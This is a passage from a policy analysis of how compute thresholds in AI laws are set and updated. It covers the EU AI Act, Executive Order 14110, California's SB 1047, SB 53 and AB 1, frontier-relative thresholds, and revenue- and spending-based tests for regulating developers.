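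When the unit changed, officials carried over several secondary limits. For each, they found a chip that matched the old MTOPS value, calculated its score under the new formula and rounded up. One limit for anti-terrorism controls had stood at 6 MTOPS, so in 2006 the government converted the performance of an Intel 386 into the new unit. For another limit, on software and technology, the Wassenaar countries instead used manufacturers' projections of the chips in production by the end of 2007. These included a chip with a score of 0.0384, and the countries set the limit at 0.04, about 4% higher.

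The case only partly supports the pacing problem. Officials revised the limits every few years, which is quick compared with the Delaney Clause, but they repeatedly did so before they had good evidence. Collingridge's account fits the spread of clusters well. By 2006, Chinese clusters built from ordinary parts were on the list of the world's fastest computers, and the government had to take them into account when setting its limit. The account fits the government's ignorance less well, because officials could have studied the military uses of fast computers before 1996 but had not done so.

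### Where the comparison with AI fails

Every change to the main export limits raised them. As ordinary computers got faster, the old limits caught machines that anyone could buy, so exporters welcomed the increases. Raising a limit removes a burden, so nobody needs time to prepare, and the 2006 limit took effect the day the government published it. An AI threshold meant to track a fixed level of danger has to come down as training methods improve. Each reduction places new duties on companies that had none, and they will ask for a transition period and may oppose the change altogether. Lowering a threshold therefore probably takes longer than the export record suggests.

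The export limits also applied to finished computers, at the time of sale. The seller could calculate a computer's rating from its design, and officials could run test programs on it. A threshold on training compute, by contrast, can apply before there is a model to test.

Computing speed was also much more closely tied to what the government worried about than training compute is to what an AI model can do. A faster computer runs a weapons simulation faster, though its design also matters. The MTOPS formula stopped working despite this direct connection, so lawmakers should expect to replace training compute as a measure at some point, which takes much longer than changing the threshold's value.

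## Powers to update the threshold later, and how they have been used

Legislators expected the 10^25 and 10^26 thresholds to become outdated, so several of their laws and bills name someone to review them. The EU gave the European Commission the power to change its threshold. President Biden's order was to use 10^26 only until the Commerce Department chose something better. California's SB 1047, which was vetoed, would have let a state agency set the threshold from a fixed date, while SB 53, which became law, requires a state department to give advice on it once a year. None of these arrangements had produced a new threshold by early December 2026.

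### The European Commission's power over 10^25

Article 51(3) of the AI Act lets the Commission change the threshold through a delegated act, a rule that amends details of an EU law under a power granted by that law. It requires the Commission to do so when a change is necessary for the threshold to reflect the state of the art, for instance because algorithms or hardware have become more efficient. But the Commission itself judges when a change is necessary, and the article sets no deadline for deciding.

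The Commission first drafts the act and must consult experts named by each member state about it, as the summary in the European Commission's *Article 97* explains. It then adopts the act and notifies the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments. Either of them can object within three months, and either can extend that period by another three, according to *Article 97 exercise of the delegation*. If both say early on that they won't object, the act can take effect sooner.

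Once the Commission adopts an act changing the threshold, the new number becomes law unless Parliament or the Council objects. The old number applies until then. Parliament and the Council can block the new number but not rewrite it. An objection requires a majority of all members of Parliament or a qualified majority of governments in the Council, so a few dissenting countries can't stop the change.

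The Commission's power to update the threshold lasts for five years from August 1, 2024. According to *Chapter XI* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, it renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes this at least three months before the period ends. The Commission must report on the delegation at least nine months before the end, so the report is due by around the end of October 2028, almost five years after negotiators settled on 10^25.

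The Commission came under pressure to use this power well before that. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported in July 2025 that France and Germany had pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. Experts including Yoshua Bengio also supported revising the threshold and giving providers a way to rebut the classification. The Act already lets providers contest it, so these experts presumably wanted an easier process. The Commission planned to brief member states on an update at the European AI Board meeting on September 18, 2025.

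The Commission had enough time to update the threshold before the duties became enforceable in August 2026. If it had adopted a delegated act on the day of the briefing, the objection period would have ended in December 2025, or in March 2026 with the extension. Even if it had adopted the act in late January, the longest possible objection period would have ended before enforcement began. In April, however, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission had still not committed to an update, with tens of models expected to pass the threshold in the coming months.

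The Commission had also preferred not to tie the threshold to its wider effort to simplify EU digital rules. That looks sensible, since a delegated act avoids a full legislative negotiation, but the full negotiation finished without the delegated act having appeared. Parliament adopted its position on the European Union's Digital Omnibus on June 16, 2026, the Council followed on June 29, and the amendments became law in July. They gave the Commission two more delegated powers and kept its existing power over the compute threshold. Rijo reported that the threshold was still 10^25 in October.

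Nobody has published a full explanation for the delay. Bertuzzi describes a tension between adapting the rules and keeping them predictable, and companies may reasonably dislike a threshold that changes while they are preparing to comply. But predictability is a much stronger argument against lowering a threshold than against raising one, because a higher threshold gives no company new duties to prepare for.

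The Commission was also behind on other work under the Act. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that Europe's standards bodies missed two deadlines for technical standards on high-risk systems. The Commission had not yet requested standards for general-purpose models. With that backlog, it could easily postpone a discretionary task.

Besides changing the threshold, the Commission can designate a single model below 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. It considers criteria such as the model's size, data, test results and number of users. This power would suit a small model trained on the outputs of a large one, because the small model's own training compute may be only 8 × 10^24 FLOP. No such designation is publicly known, and outsiders can't tell whether the Commission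 found no model that warranted one or didn't look closely.

### The number that Executive Order 14110 meant to replace

Biden's order required the Secretary of Commerce to consult the secretaries of state, defence and energy and the director of national intelligence, define the technical conditions under which developers had to report to the government, and then update those conditions regularly. Until the secretary defined those conditions, developers had to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA.

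The order therefore let reporting start quickly under a rough threshold while officials with access to better information worked on a more carefully chosen one. If they never finished, the rough threshold would stay in force for as long as the order did.

In September 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule that would have required developers to report every quarter under President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The rule kept the order's threshold of 10^26 operations for training runs. It tripled the network speed above which a computing cluster counted, so officials had evidently reviewed the order's technical conditions. The rule was still a proposal when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

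This is only weak evidence that provisional thresholds tend to stay unchanged. The order lasted less than 15 months, and no developer is publicly known to have released a model above 10^26 in that time. Officials had no list of wrongly covered models to learn from, and a case for lowering the threshold would have relied on forecasts.

The order's number went on to inspire other American bills, as CSIS notes, although the president had told an official to replace it.

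### SB 1047 and its fixed date

Under Senator Wiener's SB 1047, California's Government Operations Agency would have set the compute threshold from January 1, 2027. Until then, the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) would have covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations and that computation cost more than $100 million at market prices. A similar rule would have applied to models that developers made by fine-tuning a covered model, with a starting threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations and a cost of $10 million.

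The bill would have created a Board of Frontier Models to oversee the field. According to the bill tracker LegiPlex, the agency's regulations would have needed the board's approval before taking effect. An earlier draft, described in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047*, gave oversight to a Frontier Model Division within the agency and used the same 10^26 threshold for the period before 2027.

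If the agency had adopted no regulation by January 1, 2027, the old definition would have continued until it did. Some fallback like this is necessary, because without one a missed deadline would leave the law with no definition and nobody to apply to. But the fallback also means that missing the deadline would have had little consequence for the agency, and a company that preferred the 10^26 threshold would have benefited from every month of delay.

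The agency would also have controlled only half of the test. The $100 million condition stayed in the statute, adjusted for inflation, and it would probably have mattered more than the number of operations. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 price of about $70 million for 10^26 operations, $100 million bought about 1.4 × 10^26. If a dollar buys a third more computation each year, the same sum would buy

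1.4 × 10^26 × 1.33^3 ≈ 3.4 × 10^26

operations in 2027. Suppose the agency had then lowered the compute threshold to 10^25. The law would have covered no additional models, because every model below 3.4 × 10^26 would have been too cheap to count. Even if cloud prices were twice as high as Heim and Koessler assumed, the cost condition would have exempted everything below about 1.7 × 10^26. In practice, the agency could have used its power to narrow the law but not to widen it.

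Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, so nobody knows whether the agency would have met the deadline. A proposed ballot initiative, published as the California Attorney General's *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, uses the same basic design. Its criteria for covering a company include training with more than 10^26 operations, "or the adjusted threshold set by Commission regulation".

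### How SB 53 lost its power to update

Wiener's next bill initially gave the state a similar power to update the threshold. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis for a hearing that July, describes a draft that defined a "large developer" as anyone who had trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10^26 operations. From January 1, 2027, regulations from the state's Attorney General would define the term. As in SB 1047, the 10^26 threshold would stay in force if no regulation was issued.

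The Attorney General could adjust the definition only to keep it on "well-resourced large developers at the frontier". If smaller developers, or developers well behind the frontier, turned out to create substantial catastrophic risk, the Attorney General had to send the Legislature a proposal and could not cover them without a new law. Suppose a company with 40 employees used new methods to train a dangerous model with 5 × 10^24 operations, while the leaders were far ahead of it. The Attorney General could have sent a proposal about the company but not regulated it. The draft therefore let an official update the definition as the frontier moved, but not extend it to models trained with less compute as they began to reach a fixed level of danger.

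By September, the bill no longer included this power. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed its removal among several changes that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". Other changes raised the minimum revenue for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030. In place of the regulations, the Department of Technology would send the Legislature yearly recommendations. The committee's analyses describe both the binding power in July and the advice in September as ways to keep the bill "responsive to technological advancements".

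One reasonable objection to the July version was that the Attorney General would have decided whom the law covered and also been the only official who could sue for penalties under it. The Legislature could have avoided this conflict by giving the power to decide coverage to a different agency, as SB 1047 did, but it kept that decision for itself.

The review clause in the enacted law calls for recommendations on three definitions. "Frontier model" should apply to models at the frontier, "frontier developer" to developers who are themselves at the frontier, and "large frontier developer" to frontier developers with ample resources. The department inherited most of the Attorney General's instructions, including a preference for simple definitions that outsiders can verify. A definition based on training compute is hard for outsiders to verify while leading developers keep their compute totals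 secret.

Unlike the July version, the final text also requires the department to align its recommendations with any definition in federal law, as far as that fits the purposes of SB 53. Congress has not adopted a definition, but *The Frontier Act*, a federal bill from the Office of Representative Trahan, would use the same compute threshold as SB 53. If it passed, the department would have a legal reason to recommend keeping 10^26, even though the federal sponsors appear to have taken their definition from California.

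The recommendations take effect only if the Legislature passes a bill and the governor signs it. California bills usually take effect the following January, and a faster start needs something like an urgency clause, which takes a two-thirds vote (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). If the department reports on January 1, 2027, and the Legislature agrees at once, the new threshold would normally apply from January 2028. Over the intervening year, at the eight-month halving time, the compute needed for a given capability falls to about a third of what it was. A threshold that was exactly right when the department recommended it would therefore be almost three times too high when it took effect.

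The department had filed no report by August 2026, but it had not missed a deadline. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's register of agency reports, lists yearly due dates from January 1, 2027, into the late 2030s.

### The November 2026 report and AB 1

The first serious proposal to change California's threshold came before the department's first report was due, and through a separate process. On September 18, 2026, Newsom signed Executive Order N-9-26. According to Moses, it directed state agencies to speed up two laws on AI auditing and to recommend rules on independent verification, auditors placed inside companies, emergency shutdown and wider incident reporting. The Government Operations Agency published the result, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on November 18, after consulting four outside experts and the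 Office of Emergency Services.

The recommendations announced by the Governor of California mostly concern duties, and none is a new compute threshold. The state would set minimum safety standards, require independent testing throughout a model's development, and gain the power to order a shutdown in an emergency. It could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. The announcement describes the minimum standards as applying to "all AI companies", which, taken literally, would need no threshold.

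Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee that analysed SB 53, introduced AB 1 on December 7. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, lists a new threshold of 10^25 FLOP among the bill's main changes to SB 53. The bill also places state-assigned evaluators at the largest developers, strengthens enforcement and treats recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk.

The bill also changes the test for a large developer. The Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) puts the threshold at more than $100 million a year spent on frontier AI research and development, in place of SB 53's $500 million in revenue. A start-up with a model of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, $40 million in revenue and $150 million in spending on frontier research would have no duties under SB 53 as it stands or under the framework Anthropic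 proposed in June. But under AB 1, it would be a large frontier developer, with an evaluator from the state.

Attorney General Rob Bonta is a formal co-sponsor of AB 1, according to Mowshowitz. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have given his office power over the law's scope. Under that version, he could have adopted a new definition in time for January 1, 2027, at least for well-resourced developers at the frontier. AB 1 has to pass both houses and be signed by the next governor, Xavier Becerra, and without an urgency clause it would take effect on January 1, 2028.

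Mowshowitz strongly supports AB 1 and expects it to pass in similar form. The bill has powerful backers, including the Assembly's speaker, who is a co-author. But California legislators weakened SB 53 in its last weeks, and the compute threshold is easy to trade away because it is a single number.

A cut to 10^25 would also be a smaller correction than it looks. Suppose 10^26 was the right number for a fixed level of danger when Biden signed his order in October 2023. By January 2028, the central estimate of efficiency gains would put the equivalent at

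10^26 / 2.83^4.17 ≈ 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP

On its first day in force, AB 1's threshold would be almost eight times higher than the level needed to offset better methods. The tenfold size of the cut seems to come from lowering the exponent by one. A cut that size makes up for a little over two years of better methods, but more than four years would have passed by that first day.

### Whether the provisional number stays

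| Law or bill | Who decides on a new number | Does that decision change the law? | If nobody acts | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51(3) | European Commission; Parliament or the Council can block it | Yes | 10^25 stays | No change |
| Executive Order 14110 | Secretary of Commerce | Yes | 10^26 stays | Proposed rule kept 10^26; Trump revoked the order |
| SB 1047 | Government Operations Agency, with a board's approval | Yes, but a fixed cost condition remains | 10^26 stays | Vetoed |
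| SB 53, draft of July 2025 | Attorney General | Yes, for well-resourced developers at the frontier | 10^26 stays | Legislators removed the power |
| SB 53 as signed | Legislature, with advice from the Department of Technology | The advice alone does not | 10^26 stays | First advice due by January 1, 2027 |

A critic of these arrangements would say that the provisional threshold always becomes permanent, because legislators get credit for flexibility while leaving the hard choice to an official with other things to do. Some people who work on implementing the laws also expect early choices to last. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, says that California's initial decisions, including which companies to cover, "will ground how California manages risks for years to come".

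The record is consistent with this claim but mostly does not test it. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 before any agency could act under it, and the first review under SB 53 is not yet due. The executive order is one clear case of a threshold that stayed unchanged, but the period was short and no known model crossed the threshold during it.

Europe is the only real test so far, and the claim holds up well there. The Commission has had the power to change the threshold for 28 months and has not done so, although two large member states and independent experts demanded a change. The Commission says the threshold is meant to single out the most advanced models, but Epoch AI had counted 33 models above it by the middle of 2025. It is therefore hard to argue that the Commission kept the threshold because it still served that purpose.

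One case cannot establish a tendency, and the American export limits on fast computers are a counterexample. Officials raised those limits every few years, even when Congress made them justify each change and wait. Exporters lost sales whenever a limit fell behind, so they kept asking for increases. Providers of AI models in Europe had less reason to ask for a change, because the Commission could not enforce their duties until August 2026. If a company near the threshold now faces a fine, its government may press harder, and the threshold could change in 2027.

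AB 1 is another reason for caution about the claim, because it may replace California's threshold two years after SB 53 took effect, without any special power to do so. But the Legislature would be reopening its own law after a summer of well-publicised incidents, and a review clause should make that kind of crisis-driven process unnecessary. The department's yearly advice played no part in that process.

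In all five arrangements, the threshold stays the same unless someone does the work of changing it. A legislature could reverse this by scheduling a change that takes effect unless an agency justifies keeping the old number. SB 53, for example, could have been written to lower the threshold to 10^25 on January 1, 2027, unless the Department of Technology published reasons to keep 10^26. The department would then have had a deadline for reviewing the evidence. The risk is that the new threshold could be worse than the old one and a busy department would let it take effect anyway. That risk is probably tolerable when the threshold triggers a short transparency report, but less so when it triggers a yearly audit.

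SB 27, a California bill that Senator Josh Becker introduced on the same day as AB 1, would limit the share of their computing power that the largest developers can use to develop frontier AI. The state's Office of Emergency Services would adjust the caps every quarter, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). In *Analyzing SB 27*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say that the bill applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP and spent over $1 billion on frontier research and development in the past 12 months. They advised one of the bill's sponsors and want it to pass. Even if it does, changing SB 53's compute threshold will still require a new law.

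### Opposite pressures in Europe and California

France and Germany want the EU to raise its threshold of 10^25 FLOP, while the sponsors of AB 1 want California to lower its threshold from 10^26 to 10^25. The two campaigns differ partly because they address different concerns. The EU's heavier duties have no exemption for small providers, so smaller European companies quickly run into problems as the number of covered models rises. California's legislators worry more about capable models that the law misses, particularly since McCandlish disclosed that some models that advanced the frontier took less than 10^26 FLOP.

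If both campaigns succeeded and the EU raised its threshold tenfold, the EU and California would swap thresholds. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP now triggers systemic-risk duties in the EU but does not itself trigger any in California. After the swap, it would trigger duties in California. In the EU, its provider would keep only the basic duties for general-purpose models, such as technical documentation and a copyright policy, unless the Commission designated the model as posing systemic risk. A company that sells in both markets would still face a threshold of 10^25 in one of them.

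The powers to change thresholds are poorly matched to the changes people want. The European Commission can raise a threshold, which is the easier change, without a new law. Lowering one is harder, and in California it requires an act of the Legislature, which the companies that would be newly covered can lobby against.

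## Thresholds tied to the current frontier or to the developer

A legislature that doesn't want to keep revising a threshold can set it a fixed distance below the largest current model, so that it updates automatically. It can also apply the threshold to the companies that develop AI models instead of to the models.

### How a frontier-relative threshold works

A frontier-relative threshold covers every new model whose training compute comes within some factor, k, of the largest training run so far:

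threshold = largest training run so far ÷ k

The legislature chooses k once. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning sketch how a regulator might apply such a rule. At the start of each quarter, the regulator looks up the largest existing model. For the next three months, the duties apply to anyone who trains a model at least a tenth as large.

Suppose k is 10, the largest run is 10^26 FLOP in the first year, and the record grows fourfold a year.

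| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest run so far | 10^26 | 4 × 10^26 | 1.6 × 10^27 |
| Threshold | 10^25 | 4 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^26 |
| New model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| New model with 10^26 FLOP | Covered | Covered | Not covered |

In the third year, a company could train a model as large as the first year's record holder and have no duties. The time until that happens depends only on k and on how fast the record grows:

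years until a record-sized run is exempt = log k ÷ log(yearly growth)

With fourfold annual growth and k = 10, such a run stays covered for about 1.7 years. A larger k extends that time but also covers more models. The table compares these times with Kumar and Manning's forecast for 2025 to 2028.

| k | New models caught per year (median) | 90% range | Years until a record-sized run is exempt |
|---|---|---|---|
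| About 3 | 6–8 | 2–17 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 14–16 | 6–35 | 1.7 |
| About 32 | 20–24 | 11–55 | 2.5 |

The count for k = 10 stays at about 15 models a year, while the number of new models above a fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP more than doubles over the same period. A regulator could hire staff for 15 models a year and expect to need about as many people three years later.

The forecast is steady partly because of its assumptions. Kumar and Manning scale every model to the largest one of its year, and for each year from 2025 they draw the largest model's share of all training compute from the same range, so growth cancels out. The historical counts are better evidence. From 2020 to 2023, the number of models within a factor of ten of the record was 7, 19, 16 and 11, uneven but with no clear upward trend. Over the same years, the total number of models above a fixed threshold of 10^23 FLOP rose from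 2 to 54.

The number of models can still jump when several companies catch up with the leader. In 2024 the largest model used only about a tenth of the year's training compute, compared with nearly half in 2020. The forecast's median for 2024 is 31 models instead of 15.

### Article 3(64) and the rebuttal

The EU AI Act uses both a frontier-relative definition and a fixed compute threshold. Under Article 3(64), a model has "high-impact capabilities" if what it can do would "match or exceed" what the leading general-purpose models have been shown to do. A model with such capabilities counts as posing systemic risk, and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them. The Center for Data Innovation explains that a provider can rebut this presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced models.

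A company that trains a model with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026 has to notify the European Commission, but it can argue for an exemption from the systemic-risk duties by including test results that compare its model with the current leading models. The duties apply unless the Commission finds the argument convincing.

This argument gets easier to make every year, because the 10^25 threshold stays fixed while the most advanced models improve. A provider whose new model only matches the leaders of 2024 has a strong case now, though it would have had none then. The rebuttal therefore corrects some over-inclusion without a change to the threshold. But it works one model at a time, and the provider has to prove its case, which favours companies with lawyers and good test results.

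The rebuttal does not address models below 10^25 FLOP. One of these may well match the most advanced models and so fit the definition, but no presumption applies to it, so the Commission would have to find it and make the case for designating it.

The definition also doesn't specify how far behind the leaders a model must be to be excluded. Read literally, "match or exceed" allows no gap, so a model slightly worse than the leaders would fall outside it. The Commission has to decide which capabilities to compare, because a model can be the best in the world at finding software flaws and mediocre at everything else. Two reasonable officials could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

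### A danger that is no longer at the frontier

Suppose that in the first year of the example above, the record model with 10^26 FLOP is the first that can give real help to someone making a biological weapon. Regulators are alarmed, and the law covers it comfortably. Two years later the threshold is 1.6 × 10^26. At the eight-month halving time for training compute, a new model with the same ability needs only

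10^26 / 2.83^2 ≈ 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP

That is less than a tenth of the frontier-relative threshold, though a fixed threshold of 10^25 would still just barely cover it. The capability needed to reach the frontier-relative threshold rises about elevenfold a year, which is a fourfold increase from larger runs multiplied by an almost threefold increase from better methods. Models with a given dangerous capability therefore fall below it much sooner than they fall below a fixed threshold.

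A threshold tied to the frontier stops covering older models as the frontier advances, which is sometimes acceptable. If a model is dangerous because it can find flaws in software, defenders may have used similar models to fix most of those flaws within two years. But a recipe for a pathogen doesn't become harmless because a better model exists. Kumar and Manning argue that the choice between a fixed threshold and one tied to the frontier depends on whether risk comes from a model's absolute size or from its size relative to the frontier.

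The Center for Data Innovation asks Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal agency, develop a definition that changes over time and is based on the capabilities relevant to catastrophic risk. It also wants the definition to cover relatively few models. These aims are compatible while only a few models are dangerous. Once cheap models have the same capabilities, the definition can stay that narrow only by leaving out dangerous models.

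### A record that nobody can check

Regulators can't apply a threshold tied to the largest training run unless they know how large that run was. David Sacks puts leading models at about 10^27 FLOP, while Nesov's guess for Claude Fable 5.0 is 3 × 10^26. If the threshold is a tenth of the largest run (k = 10), it would be 10^26 FLOP on the first figure and 3 × 10^25 on the second. A developer planning a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP can't tell whether the law will apply.

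This would be a serious defect under California's criteria for revising SB 53, which favour definitions that let a developer know its status before training and that outsiders can verify. A regulator could collect the totals in confidence and publish only the resulting threshold, but it would have to round the number, because competitors could otherwise multiply it by ten to get the leading developer's total. The regulator would also miss runs in other countries and any that a company did not disclose.

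Because the largest run so far can only grow, a developer that starts a training run below the threshold would at least know that it will stay below, unless the regulator lowers its estimate of the largest run.

One developer could also exempt all its rivals. If the others train with 3 × 10^26 FLOP and one developer uses 10^28, the threshold rises to 10^27 and covers only that developer. Measuring from the third-largest run would prevent this, but would require knowing three secret compute figures instead of one.

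### A small run that overtakes the large ones

The compute version of the design also assumes that the largest models are the most capable. Caputo (2025) explains that regulators could rely on this for a while because scaling up pretraining took enormous resources, which made the companies doing it easy to track, and because scaling laws roughly predicted what each new run would produce. Caputo sees increasing evidence that this period is ending, which would have serious consequences for rules that depend on the assumption.

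OpenAI's o1-mini, from September 2024, is an early example. It was far smaller than the full o1 but could outperform many leading models in mathematics and programming. Anthropic's disclosure about its 2026 models is a stronger example. If Sacks is right about the largest runs, a frontier-relative threshold with k = 10 would have been 10^26 in 2026, the same as the threshold in the state laws. It would therefore also have missed the models that advanced the frontier with less compute.

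Article 3(64) handles this case better because it compares capabilities. A small model that beats all the others is by definition among the most advanced. But nobody can know that until it has been trained and tested, so the definition can't give the early warning that lawmakers wanted from a compute threshold.

A frontier-relative threshold suits a law meant to learn about new abilities where they first appear. It keeps a small regulator focused on the newest and least understood models, and keeps its workload roughly level. Such a law is supposed to stop covering last year's models, though a threshold based on compute still needs some way to catch breakthroughs in models trained with less of it. A frontier-relative threshold is a poor choice for a law meant to control a known danger, because the danger can spread to many cheap models after the threshold has moved up with the frontier.

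### The case for regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that a law on frontier AI should cover large developers instead of particular models. They see AI developers as more like banks than drug manufacturers, because developers keep changing their models and the way they use them. American law regulates many banks and insurers as companies, because their products change quickly and a failure inside a bank can make a safe product risky overnight. The law approves drugs one at a time, because developing a drug is slow and a pill on the shelf doesn't change when the manufacturer gets careless.

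Some risks also have little to do with any one model. A thief could steal an algorithm that lets a foreign government train powerful models. An employee could sabotage the systems a company uses for safety. Or a developer could run hundreds of small models as a team, each far below any compute threshold.

A threshold based on the company also avoids some hard questions about how to count compute and which models are covered. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should count compute twice when a run fails and restarts from a saved copy, and how to treat a model that keeps learning after release. Their hardest question is whether a new model trained below the threshold should be covered if it uses a better network design discovered by a covered model. Each state could answer these questions differently, so the same model could be covered in one state and exempt in another.

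Under a company threshold, the law doesn't need to define when an altered model becomes a new one. The developer could report at regular intervals on any dangerous behaviour it finds in models it trains, stores or deploys. This duty might well have covered the hack of Hugging Face. Pho reported that the hack fell outside SB 53's reporting rules, even though OpenAI is one of the largest developers in the world.

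The two authors offer sample wording that covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year or plans to in the current one. They expect such a figure to need updating far less often than a compute threshold, because companies change more slowly than models.

That is probably true, but money thresholds also drift. Hardware spending on the largest training runs has roughly tripled every year. A company whose research budget grew that fast would go from $40 million to more than $1 billion in three years, perhaps without ever being near the frontier. The main advantage of a money threshold is that legislators understand budgets better than reinforcement learning.

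A company might try to split its spending among several subsidiaries so that none of them reaches $1 billion. In other fields, courts and regulators have dealt with this by treating companies under common control as one. SB 53 similarly counts a developer's revenue "together with its affiliates", according to the text published by the California Department of Technology. A company could also avoid some rules by moving its research. A proposed California ballot measure, for example, would cover companies with substantial AI research and development in the state, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026).

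Ball and Ramakrishnan take the under-inclusion objection more seriously. If models well behind the frontier could help many people make biological weapons, rules for the biggest companies would miss most of the danger. They admit they have no very good answer except heavy investment in protecting society against misuse. They still think the leading companies would need their own rules even then, which seems right, but those rules would be the wrong choice for a legislature mainly worried about biological weapons.

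Ball's stake in the issue has changed since they wrote it. He went to work for the White House, and by November 2026, when the Carnegie Endowment published *Trust but Verify*, he was at OpenAI, which any such threshold would cover.

### Revenue in the preceding calendar year

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that when the most compute-intensive models cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train, a compute threshold set at their level automatically exempted smaller developers. As training at that level gets cheaper, the threshold exempts fewer of them.

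SB 53 combines its compute threshold with a test of gross revenue "in the preceding calendar year". Developers with revenue above $500 million have heavier duties, several of which concern the company as a whole, including how it manages the risks of using its own models internally. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that such a mix could be a sensible step towards a threshold based entirely on the company.

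The revenue test uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so it can lag behind a company's growth. Suppose a company has $300 million in revenue in 2026, and its 2027 revenue passes $500 million in March. It does not become a large frontier developer until January 1, 2028. If it trains and releases a much more powerful model in the nine months between, it does not have to publish a safety framework.

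A company's revenue for 2026 also depends on sales of its existing models, many of which date from 2025 or earlier. The model it is training now may be far more capable, and those sales are almost no help in predicting that.

An advantage of using last year's revenue is that a company knows the figure in January, and so does everyone else if its shares are publicly traded. Revenue meets California's criteria of early, simple and verifiable answers better than almost anything else a legislature could measure. A test based on planned spending covers a company sooner, but outsiders can't see its budget, and a company that plans to spend $1.2 billion could report $950 million.

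Brookings reports a concern that SB 53 creates a "regulatory cliff", with companies keeping training runs just below 10^26 operations or arranging their business to stay under the revenue threshold. Avoiding the revenue threshold seems unlikely for now, because turning away customers to avoid publishing a safety framework would make little business sense. Stopping a training run at 9 × 10^25 operations would mean giving up much less, particularly for a developer with efficient methods.

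### A laboratory with no sales

A hypothetical laboratory has raised $3 billion and sells nothing. It spent $300 million on frontier research last year, plans to spend $1.5 billion this year, and has started a training run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP. All the tests in the table except the last also require a model above a compute threshold, and this run would meet that requirement.

| Law or proposal | Test on the company | Result for the laboratory |
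|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Over $500 million revenue last year | Lighter duties only |
| FRONTIER Act bill | Over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI spending in 36 months | Not a large developer |
| Anthropic's framework | Over $500 million a year in AI revenue, or over $1 billion a year on AI research and development | Covered once its yearly spending passes $1 billion |
| AB 1 | Over $100 million a year on frontier research and development | Large developer |
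| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording | Over $1 billion on research and development last year or planned this year | Covered from the start of the year |

A revenue test can miss a laboratory that has no customers, even if it has the chips and researchers to train a dangerous model. Spending tests do better, and the one that includes planned spending applies before the laboratory has spent the money. The federal bill counts spending but also requires some revenue, which partly undoes the benefit.

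### A small firm with an open model

Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone can download and adapt them. Suppose a firm with 15 employees takes an open model that another company trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and uses another 10^22 FLOP to make it better at finding security flaws.

SB 53 counts both the original run and later fine-tuning toward a model's total computing power, as Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains, so the adapted model is well above 10^26. The firm is still exempt because a frontier developer must be someone who "has used, or intends to use" that much computing power, and this firm has used about a thirty-thousandth of the total. It is also exempt from the heavier duties under every spending and revenue test in the table.

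For most firms of this kind, that is the right result. Many adapt open models for customer service or accounting, and they know much less about the model than the company that trained it. But a small amount of further training can remove a model's safeguards or add knowledge that the original developer carefully left out. Neither the company's size nor the compute it used indicates whether this has happened.

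The EU might reach some of these firms, since Kumar and Manning point out that its rules could apply to companies that modify a model as well as to the original developer. In November 2026, the Governor of California announced minimum standards for all AI companies. These would go further, but unless they were very light, thousands of harmless firms would spend money complying with them. It may be more practical to make the original developer test what others could do with the weights before it publishes them, since nobody can recall them afterwards.

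### Combined tests

Most current proposals combine a compute threshold with a test of the developer. If a developer must meet both conditions, the law covers fewer harmless developers but misses more dangerous ones. Suppose each test, used alone, misses 10% of the developers it should cover and wrongly covers 10% of the others, and the errors are independent. A law that requires both then misses 19% and wrongly covers 1%. These rates are reversed if meeting either test is enough. In practice, the errors are less independent, since a small, efficient company can easily fall below both thresholds, but the same tradeoff applies.

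Anthropic's proposal requires both a model above 10^25 FLOP and a large developer, but the developer's size almost entirely determines who is covered. A 10^25 FLOP training run will cost around $3 million in 2027, which is 0.3% of the budget of a company that spends $1 billion a year on AI research. Almost any company with that budget that builds general-purpose models will therefore have trained one that large. The compute condition mainly excludes big companies that spend their money on something else, such as self-driving cars.

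Lowering the compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 still matters only for a large developer with methods so efficient that it might never train a model above 10^26. SB 53 would then not apply to that developer at all, whereas it would be hard for the developer to stay below 10^25. The size condition also addresses most of Sacks's complaint about start-ups.

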